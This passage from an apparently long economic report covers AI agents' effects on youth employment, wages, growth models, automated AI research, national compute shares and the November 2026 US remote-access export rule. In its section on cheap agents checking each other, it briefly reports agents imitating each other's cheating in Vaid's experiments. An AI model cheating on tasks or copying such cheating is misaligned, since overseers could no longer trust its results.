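Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms or control for interest rates or remote work, but it shrinks a lot when they control for education. In the sample they use to check earlier trends, young people's employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves this difference to 9 points. Adding controls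 for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

That could mean something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or that AI affects employment through the jobs graduates do. Occupations exposed to AI had also started to diverge from unexposed ones before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

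A weak market for new hires is the main rival to AI as an explanation for falling employment among young workers. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens found that the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, while the rate for older workers barely changed, CIO Dive reports. They see a narrower role for AI and describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which firms keep their staff but recruit little, so people looking for a first job suffer most.

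Research at the regional Federal Reserve banks suggests that both AI and a general slowdown in hiring have made jobs harder to find. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs more often. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, found that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the overall decline in job-finding since mid-2023, which AI cannot easily explain. A reasonable reading is that the general slowdown has hurt young people everywhere and that AI has made it worse in some occupations.

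### Why other studies find little or nothing

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes how the Budget Lab at Yale University studied the whole labour market by comparing the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should have shrunk, but the mix was broadly stable. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

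This result is compatible with the ADP result. The two most exposed groups accounted for 57% of employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in November 2022, so an 11% fall in those groups removed about 6% of the jobs held by people that age. Because they make up less than a tenth of the sample, the loss is at most about 0.6% of all jobs, too little to change the mix of occupations noticeably. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) likewise found a link only for younger workers and concluded that AI had only slightly affected total unemployment.

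Studies of new graduates conflict more directly. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's household survey for June to August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking as unemployed did not change the result. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates in the most exposed subjects.

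Some of this difference comes from what the studies count. A graduate who works in a shop because they cannot get a programming job counts as employed but earns less, and the Census Bureau paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu also looked for a jump in a single summer, and a gap that widens a little each year may not produce one. Their comparison covered all graduates, which would dilute an effect confined to a few subjects.

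The evidence on wages also conflicts. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's index to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. In the ADP data, by contrast, employment changed and base pay did not. Apollo's data combine workers of all ages, which could hide a fall in employment among the youngest, while ADP's measure leaves out bonuses and so could miss a fall in pay.

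Edlich and Slok's wage result deserves some caution. They found the steepest decline, 24.3%, among service workers and no significant effect on top earners. Language models mostly do office work, so it would be surprising if they had hurt service workers most. Low-paid workers received unusually large raises after the pandemic, and the end of those raises might explain part of the decline.

### Official figures for late 2026

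The latest official figures do not show mass displacement. U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected 90,000 new ones, and revisions removed another 78,000 from September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). But unemployment fell to 4% that month (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

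Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) reports the lowest unemployment rate since January 2025 and treats the fall in payrolls as ordinary monthly noise. Average hourly earnings were 3.0% higher than a year earlier (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026). If agents were already putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should be rising. These figures cannot rule out smaller effects on particular groups, and they cover a period when only a few million agents were running at once.

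### Why 100 million agents would not mean 100 million lost jobs

Li and Bye project enough agents to work the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and compare them with the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The comparison is a useful indication of scale, but it is not a forecast of unemployment. If 3 million agents run nonstop today, they already work as many hours as about 13 million full-time employees. If each of those hours replaced an hour of human work, there might already be a crisis, but the United States has only 6.9 million unemployed people in total.

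One reason is that many agent-hours produce nothing an employer can use. Another is that agents do work nobody would have paid a person to do. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) predicts that clients will give agents even minor tasks once the cost is low enough. For example, a company might have agents read every customer review it has ever received, although it would never have hired staff for that. The chips will also serve customers worldwide, so comparing the agents they run with one country's workforce is misleading.

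Falling wages can also limit job losses. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a perfect substitute for labour and shows that it displaces workers in a fixed proportion only if the wage stays the same. When wages can fall, employers keep some of the people they would otherwise have replaced, but workers who keep their jobs earn less.

Even if only one agent-hour in twenty replaced an hour of paid human work, the projected frontier agents would do the work of 7 to 35 million full-time employees. Nobody has measured the actual replacement rate. It will probably vary widely between occupations, and it will rise as agents become more reliable.

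### Countries that export office services

AI affects a larger share of jobs in rich countries, where more people work in offices. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2024 that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. Exposed jobs include those that AI could make more productive as well as those it could replace.

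Evidence from outside the United States is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites research that found less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in both Britain and the United States. Policy Gradients describes a 2026 study that found no loss of employment from AI adoption in the United States or Europe. Neither result provides much evidence about countries that sell office work to foreign clients.

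The Philippines and India face a particular risk. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion, or roughly 8% of the country's GDP. India's technology and outsourcing companies employ more than 5 million. Much of this work is delivered over the internet and follows written procedures, so it relies largely on codified knowledge, which agents handle best. Clients have also already separated these tasks from the rest of their business, so the tasks are easy to reassign.

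Low wages give these workers some protection. Suppose an American employee costs $40 an hour and one in the Philippines costs $12. A wage ceiling of $28 would affect only the American, and the price of agents would have to fall by more than half before they undercut the Philippine worker. Clients might send more work abroad for a while if staff there used agents to take on harder tasks. But if AI prices fall as fast as the higher estimates suggest, this protection would last only months.

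An exporting country also gets less of the benefit when work becomes cheaper. An American bank that replaces a call centre in Manila with AI agents keeps the savings or passes them on to American customers, who will spend most of the money at home. The Philippines loses wages, tax revenue and foreign currency. If clients cut their spending on Philippine services by a fifth, the country would lose about $7.6 billion a year, or 1.6% of GDP, not counting the lost income of shops and landlords that depend on those wages.

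New jobs checking agents' work could replace some of those lost. At six minutes of checking for each agent-hour, 30 million agents would need about 13 million checkers, and countries with many experienced, English-speaking office workers could supply them more cheaply than the United States. The new jobs would favour people who know the work well enough to spot mistakes, so they would be less help to school leavers hoping for a first job in a call centre.

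### What governments could do

Most existing help goes to people who lose a job. Wage insurance, for example, pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, which encourages people to return to work sooner. It would be valuable if agents began to replace experienced staff, but it does little about the problem visible in the ADP data, because graduates who haven't found a first job have no earlier wage to insure. In the United States, they usually cannot claim unemployment benefits either.

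Subsidies for apprenticeships and entry-level jobs fit that evidence better. Employers have less reason to train beginners if agents can do beginners' work, but they will still need experienced people in ten years, and each firm would rather another firm paid for the training. But governments would also pay for many hires that employers would have made anyway. If the shortage of entry-level jobs is mainly due to a weak market, it may disappear without a subsidy.

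Retraining has wide support because it could give people a new career and not only an income. It works best when people can predict which jobs will need workers. Agents are improving quickly, so a two-year course could prepare someone for tasks that agents can do by the time it ends. Courses for physical or personal work carry less of this risk, though pay in those jobs could fall if too many people moved into them.

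A tax on agents, or a rule that a person must do or approve certain work, would slow automation. Restrepo's model offers some support for slowing it, since workers have the most to lose when it arrives suddenly. A delay would give them time to move or retire. But customers would pay more, companies could run their agents abroad, and officials would struggle to distinguish agents from ordinary software. Rules that require a person are easier to defend in fields such as medicine, where they also protect the public from errors.

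If pay eventually falls for most people, governments would have to supply income in some other way. Restrepo mentions two options, a universal income and treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. A universal income reaches people whether or not they can find work, and nobody has to prove that they lost a job to AI. But paying $1,000 a month to each of the 342 million people in the United States would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. Li and Bye calculate that the chips' annual revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion at the end of 2027, and AI companies would need most of that for their own costs.

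Public ownership of computing power would give citizens an income that grew with the AI industry, without a new tax every time labour's share of income fell. It would also expose them to the industry's risks. Chips lose value within a few years, and a government that bought them during a shortage could lose a lot of money if a glut followed. A stake in AI companies would spread the risk, but it would give the government a financial reason to regulate them leniently.

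Governments do not have to choose all of this now, and better measurement would help them decide when to act. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job losses through the state's unemployment insurance claims. Claims data appear quickly but miss people who were never hired, so a tracker also needs data on hiring by age and occupation.

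Countries that export services have fewer options. An American universal income would not reach a former call-centre worker in Manila, and the Philippine government cannot easily tax the profits of AI companies based elsewhere. It could tax purchases of foreign AI services, but that would raise costs for local firms trying to adapt. Training experienced staff to supervise agents is cheaper and could start at once, but it would help only if foreign clients still want people in that role.

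## How much faster could an economy with many agents grow?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% (AI Frontiers, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, 2026). By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts would be nearly a quadrillion dollars, more than the world now produces in ten years. Much of that gap depends on how far a large supply of agents can make up for things that stay scarce, such as human labour and laboratory time.

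### The case for very fast growth

An economy can add machines by investing more of its income, but it cannot add people quickly. In US businesses outside farming, total hours worked have risen by only 0.4% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in one recent year.

Epoch AI bases its case for rapid growth on this contrast. If a shortage of labour limits output, and AI can fully replace human workers, companies can buy labour in the form of chips. The extra output pays for more chips, which supply more labour. The economy can then grow about as fast as factories can make chips and the equipment to go with them. Economists who study this possibility often call growth above 30% a year "explosive". At 30%, output doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2%, roughly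 the normal rate for the United States.

In October 2025, Epoch AI thought OpenAI's 7 million digital workers would be too few for explosive growth even if they could do everything people do, because the world's workforce was more than a hundred times larger. Li's estimate for frontier agents at the end of 2027 is 140 to 720 million full-time equivalents, or about 4% to 20% of a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year from then, agents would work more hours than people within about two years. At 2.6-fold a year, it would take up to three and a half years.

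The cost of chips could limit this growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP. If that spending doubled every year, it would reach 80% of GDP after five years. Cheaper chips or a faster-growing economy would ease the problem. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) suggests that the boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, an enormous sum but far less than yearly doubling would require.

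### How scarce tasks limit output

Computing power has already increased enormously without much effect on economic growth. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who says that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive". US growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. Jones compares the economy to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. The failure of one seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however well the other parts worked.

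A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose agents can do 30% of an economy's tasks, measured by their share of costs, and the number of agents rises a hundredfold, so that they do a hundred times as much of this work. If tasks substitute fairly easily for one another, a standard formula for output is:

output = (agent work)^0.3 × (all other work)^0.7

A hundredfold increase in agent work then multiplies output by 100^0.3, or about 4.

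Suppose instead that every product needs a fixed amount of every task. Of every 100 workers, 30 do tasks that agents can take over and 70 do the rest. Once agents have taken over those tasks, the 30 can join the other 70, and output can rise to at most 100 ÷ 70, or about 1.43, times its earlier level, however many agents there are. If the 30 cannot do the remaining work, output does not rise at all.

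Most real cases lie between these two. Economists measure how easily one task can make up for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when every task is strictly essential and 1 in the formula above. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the most that output can rise when machines do a share s of the work in unlimited quantities and nothing else changes:

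output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table applies this to a share of 30%. The last column adds the gain from moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks, a further factor of 1.43.

| σ | Agent work rises 100-fold | Agent work unlimited | Unlimited, and freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
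| 0.75 | 2.24 | 2.92 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 3.98 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is 0.5 or less, a hundred times as much agent work raises output almost as much as an infinite amount would. Beyond that, more agents of the same kind add almost nothing, and the economy gains only when agents learn to do more kinds of work. With σ at 0.5 and workers staying where they are, raising the agents' share of tasks from 30% to 60% lifts the ceiling from 1.43 to 2.5. A forecast of the number of agents is therefore a poor guide to growth without a forecast of what they can do.

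These gains raise the level of output only once, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take to arrive. Spread over ten years, a 1.43-fold gain adds about 3.6 percentage points a year, and a fourfold gain adds about 15. Even with strict bottlenecks, the United States could grow at more than twice its usual rate for a decade, provided that displaced workers found other useful work.

### Which assumption fits which horizon?

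The assumption that every task is essential is closer to the truth over the next few years. A hospital that can get any amount of paperwork done for free still needs the same number of nurses on each ward, and its former clerks cannot become nurses within a year. Similarly, a builder with perfect plans still has to wait for the concrete.

Over a decade or more, substitution gets easier as firms redesign their products around whatever has become cheap, customers buy more of those products, and workers retrain or retire. Even then, the fourfold figure is probably too high for a fixed 30% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in a study that covers seven decades, and they cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. Epoch AI's growth model uses about 0.6, which limits the gain to about 2.5-fold even if every freed worker moves. The long-run gain could be higher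 because agents are unlikely to stop at 30% of tasks.

### What recent growth models predict

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity at a given task rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

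Their measure of automation is shaky because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the tool's figure, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulated the future in a model where automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. That scenario starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the actual rate, so the economy has not followed it so far.

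Epoch AI's GATE model gives much faster growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model treats AI as labour that companies can accumulate by investing in chips and better software. They also ran a version in which investors are uncertain, AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, and workers cannot move between tasks.

| Model | Assumption | Annual growth |
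|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | AI continues the historical pattern | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti | The whole economy improves like computers | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| GATE | Default settings, AI can do 30% of tasks | over 20% |
| GATE | Added frictions, AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% |

Potlogea and Ho do not take GATE's numbers literally. They consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, many times what companies were spending, and it leaves out the time firms need to adopt a technology and the robots that physical work requires. They conclude only that anyone who is nearly certain that explosive growth will happen, or that it won't, is overconfident.

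The two models differ less on bottlenecks than the table suggests. With σ at about 0.6, automating 30% of tasks can raise output to at most roughly 2.5 times its original level, which an economy growing 20% a year would reach in five years. This rough calculation ignores new investment in other equipment, but it suggests GATE's boom can last only if AI keeps taking on new tasks quickly. Jones and Tonetti, who calibrate automation to the past, assume it mostly won't. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, but again only if automation advances fast enough.

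There is also disagreement about how much of the economy agents must take over before growth accelerates. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that machines must first remove the vast majority of weak links. By the formula above, with σ at 0.3, unlimited automation of 95% of tasks multiplies output by only 3.6 if the displaced workers don't move into the remaining 5%. If they all did, output would multiply by about 70. Nobody expects all of them to move, but the gain depends heavily on whether people can change jobs.

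### Agents that improve AI research

Automation could advance much faster than in the past if agents did the research that makes AI better. Improved models would do more of the next round of research, and more efficient software would let the same chips run more agents. Few people do this research now. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff in total. If 1% of 3 million agents did useful AI research, that would be 30,000 agents, three times the number of staff.

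Whether such a loop would keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the loop with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and finds that continued acceleration requires two things at once. Agents have to take on a growing share of research tasks, or people become the bottleneck. Each chip also has to do more work on the tasks agents can already do, or a fixed amount of automated research is divided among more and more tasks.

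Tadepalli measures both as returns to research. For efficiency, the formula is:

return = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The model uses logarithmic growth rates, so the return on efficiency research is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. A return above 1 means that doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the work each chip can do, so the next doubling comes sooner. If the return is below 1, progress slows down. The return on expanding the range of tasks is 3.45, well above 1.

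A value of 1.07 is too close to 1 to show whether acceleration would sustain itself. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from the range of published estimates, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of runaway progress. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore do more to resolve the uncertainty than better measurements of anything else in the model.

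#### Do experiments set the pace?

Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run automated researchers but not those that run their experiments, which could also be a bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as another question of substitution, between thinking and computing power for experiments. Tadepalli notes that estimates of how easily one can substitute for the other range from not at all to fairly easily.

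In Jones and Tonetti's formula, the speedup depends heavily on σ. If experiments account for half the cost of AI research and their number stays fixed, unlimited thinking at no cost would double the pace of research when σ is 0.5, but multiply it by eight when σ is 0.75. Agents that choose better experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Sherburn's tests, would loosen the limit set by the fixed number of experiments. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could also hold back millions of automated researchers.

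#### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two people who disagree about this loop. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that over the next three years the loop becomes strong enough to produce about ten years of progress in six months on a fixed pool of chips. Erdil said there was not enough evidence for high confidence in such a loop. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

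Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. He thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and expects rapid progress to follow. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but he expects such weaknesses to disappear quickly once research speeds up.

Both agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that even the lower one justifies serious planning. The evidence so far does not clearly favour either. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents failed to match a single human-written paper, yet in the same year agents solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. That success may only partly carry over to AI research, because testing an idea there usually takes an expensive training run rather than just a proof checker.

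In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) takes a position closer to Kokotajlo's, defending a forecast of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human experts, by 2030. Patel also concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

GDP would not grow as fast as AI improves. Potlogea and Ho note that people usually imagine a software feedback loop making models enormously better without changing economic growth much. Physical work would remain, and automating it would require robots. Erdil expects that by next year AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Factories would then have to build those robots in large numbers.

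### Research agents at the US Energy Department

Some governments hope to use agents to speed up science more widely. Darío Gil, the US Energy Department's undersecretary for science, says the department is already deploying agents across its national laboratories and working towards a broader network (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). The work is connected with the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in scientific research.

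The laboratories would be a good place to test the bottleneck argument. They have large supercomputers, but only a limited number of teams can use their particle accelerators, X-ray sources and similar instruments at once. Agents could analyse results and plan experiments much faster, but this would not create more instrument time. If useful discoveries increased anyway, better choice of experiments would be a likely reason. To show this, the department would need to publish the number of useful discoveries per hour of instrument time.

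### What has shown up in the economy so far

AI's clearest effect on economic output comes from building data centres, not from the work agents do in them. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the US economy with one that had no data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

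These effects are small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that three quarters of it went on imports, which add nothing to US output. When the economy is already near full employment, extra demand also pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment. Private investment outside computing and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

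The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a much larger figure, an earlier estimate by Furman that data centres and related investment produced about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. This share does not show how much smaller the economy would have been without the boom, because some of the money and workers would have gone elsewhere. The later simulation is meant to account for that. It may understate the boom's effect, because, as Furman warns in *What If?*, the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods.

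If data-centre spending stays at the level Furman expects for the end of 2026, the effect on GDP reaches about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect reaches 0.7%. If the boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is well short of a recession in this model.

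Official statistics may also miss some of the gain. In an August 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that these statistics had understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. The company designs its chips there but has them made abroad. The understatement could grow to 2 percentage points by 2028.

A paper described in the newsletter Import AI estimates that the US "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year, yet little of that growth appears in GDP. One likely reason is that AI companies pass on much of their progress as lower prices and better models, which official price indices capture poorly.

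#### Productivity

If agents were already doing a lot of useful work, output per hour should be rising faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised figures of 8 December 2026 show that productivity outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter itself, the fastest since 2020 and well above the first estimate of 3.6%, but at an average rate of only about 1.6% in the three quarters before that.

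The longer trend has improved too. Since late 2019, productivity has risen 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But 2.3% is close to the 2.2% average since 1947, and the period begins three years before ChatGPT. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread, but they expect large effects eventually.

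Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The Nightly cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found underlying gains close to zero after removing the effect of investment. Tighter immigration policy can raise average productivity without making anyone more productive, because it removes workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low.

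Small effects are unsurprising at this stage of adoption. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five US workers said that AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. But Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Firms that use it need time to reorganise, and meanwhile they may pay for both agents and the staff whose work the agents will eventually take over.

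The December release shows that workers received 52.7% of the output of US nonfarm businesses in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. This resembles what Restrepo's model predicts for an automated economy, but AI cannot yet explain much of the low share if its effect on production is as small as Furman and the Federal Reserve's staff believe. For now, rising profit margins are a more plausible cause, since nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output were 18.7% higher than a year earlier.

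## Which countries could run the most agents?

On present trends, most of the world's agents will run in the United States, because most of the chips are there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI estimated these shares from customs records and data on domestic production. China's share includes the chips it makes itself.

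### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

An AI chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a company from a third. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and some of their data centres are abroad. Most developers of frontier models rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean firm, the agents it runs on them count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use.

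The same mismatch exists in the rest of the industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies are active in nine of them, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are active in one, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip packaging and testing. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's nationality nor its location is enough to give a government control.

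Estimates of the American lead over China in AI computing power range between about five to one and nine to one. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the large chip clusters in Epoch AI's data, and China had 15%. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from a Japanese bank, shows the same shares, but it isn't independent evidence because it uses Epoch AI's data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in the cluster data as a minimum, because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its data centres. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the lead at roughly seven to one, close to Epoch AI's customs-based estimate.

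### What these shares imply for the number of agents

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It applies Epoch AI's shares to Li's estimate of how many agents could run on chips shipped through 2027.

| Location of chips | Share of computing power | Agents on frontier models | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 22–122 million | 1.4 billion |
| China | about 10% | 3–17 million | 190 million |
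| All other countries | about 18% | 5–31 million | 340 million |

The calculation assumes that new chips will go to the same countries as those shipped since 2022, and that all of them will run agents nonstop. It also treats computing power as equally useful everywhere. That probably overstates China's share of agents, because the newest chips outperform older ones at running agents by more than the difference in arithmetic speed. A country with mostly older chips will therefore have a smaller share of agents than of computing power.

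The frontier figures for China are also hypothetical because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. The range shows how many agents China could run if it had models that needed as much hardware as the American ones.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) starts from a nine-to-one US lead over China in computing power and concludes that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers of equal quality. If China used half its chips for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units of computing power left to run workers and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This counts the US research only once. If four competing US companies each matched China's research, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

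### When can many cheap agents match fewer strong ones?

China could run more agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro than the United States could on frontier models. But DeepSeek publishes its model, so American companies can run it too, and they have over seven times as much computing power. China would have more agents only if American companies chose more expensive models, which they would do only where they expected better results.

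The earlier formula for the human time saved by an agent-hour, v × (p − k), gives a rough estimate of how many cheap agents match one strong agent. Suppose both kinds work at the same speed v, and checking an attempt takes a tenth as long as doing the task (k = 0.1). If 60% of the strong agent's attempts are usable and 30% of the cheap agent's are, it takes 2.5 cheap agents to save as much time as one strong agent. China's 190 million cheap agents would then save as much time as 76 million strong ones, which is well within the American range.

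Cheap agents are a much worse substitute for better ones on hard tasks that people have to check. If a cheap agent succeeds 10% of the time, a person will check ten attempts on average to find one that works, which takes as long as doing the task themselves, so running more of these agents saves no time. If a computer can check the results, seven independent attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success, slightly better than one attempt by an agent that succeeds half the time. Cheap agents are therefore most competitive in work such as coding, where software tests catch many errors.

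Cheap agents might also check each other. *Agents of Change*, by Krejsa and Şerban von Davier, cites early research in which groups of specialised agents were more accurate than a single model. The gain would be smaller if the agents were copies of one model with the same blind spots, or if they imitated each other's cheating, as agents did in Vaid's experiments.

A country with fewer chips can partly catch up by waiting for agents to need less computing power. Wang estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. At Roodman's average rate, the cost of a given level of performance falls about sevenfold in nine months, roughly matching the gap in computing power between the two countries. If that saving came entirely from lower computing needs, China could run about as many agents of last winter's standard as the United States could of today's. Those agents would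 be good enough for routine office work, but less useful for tasks that agents have only just learned to do.

### US export controls in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Until recently, Chinese companies could generally avoid the restrictions by renting remote access to the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 prevents much of this. The US Commerce Department's export control office says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing controls (BIS, 2026).

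*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to other countries under a US arms embargo.

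The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia B300 has about 54,000 units, based on Epoch AI's figure for its speed, so the threshold equals roughly 220 of these chips. On the earlier estimates of sessions per chip, they could run about 4,000 to 7,000 DeepSeek agents, or 70 to 220 frontier agents. The rule counts linked sites together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading customers across them.

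Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

The rule may take computing power away from Chinese companies without reducing the world's supply, since operators can rent the same chips to other customers. In the short term, though, projects have stalled. Bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres were on hold even before BIS issued the rule (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud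 business (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

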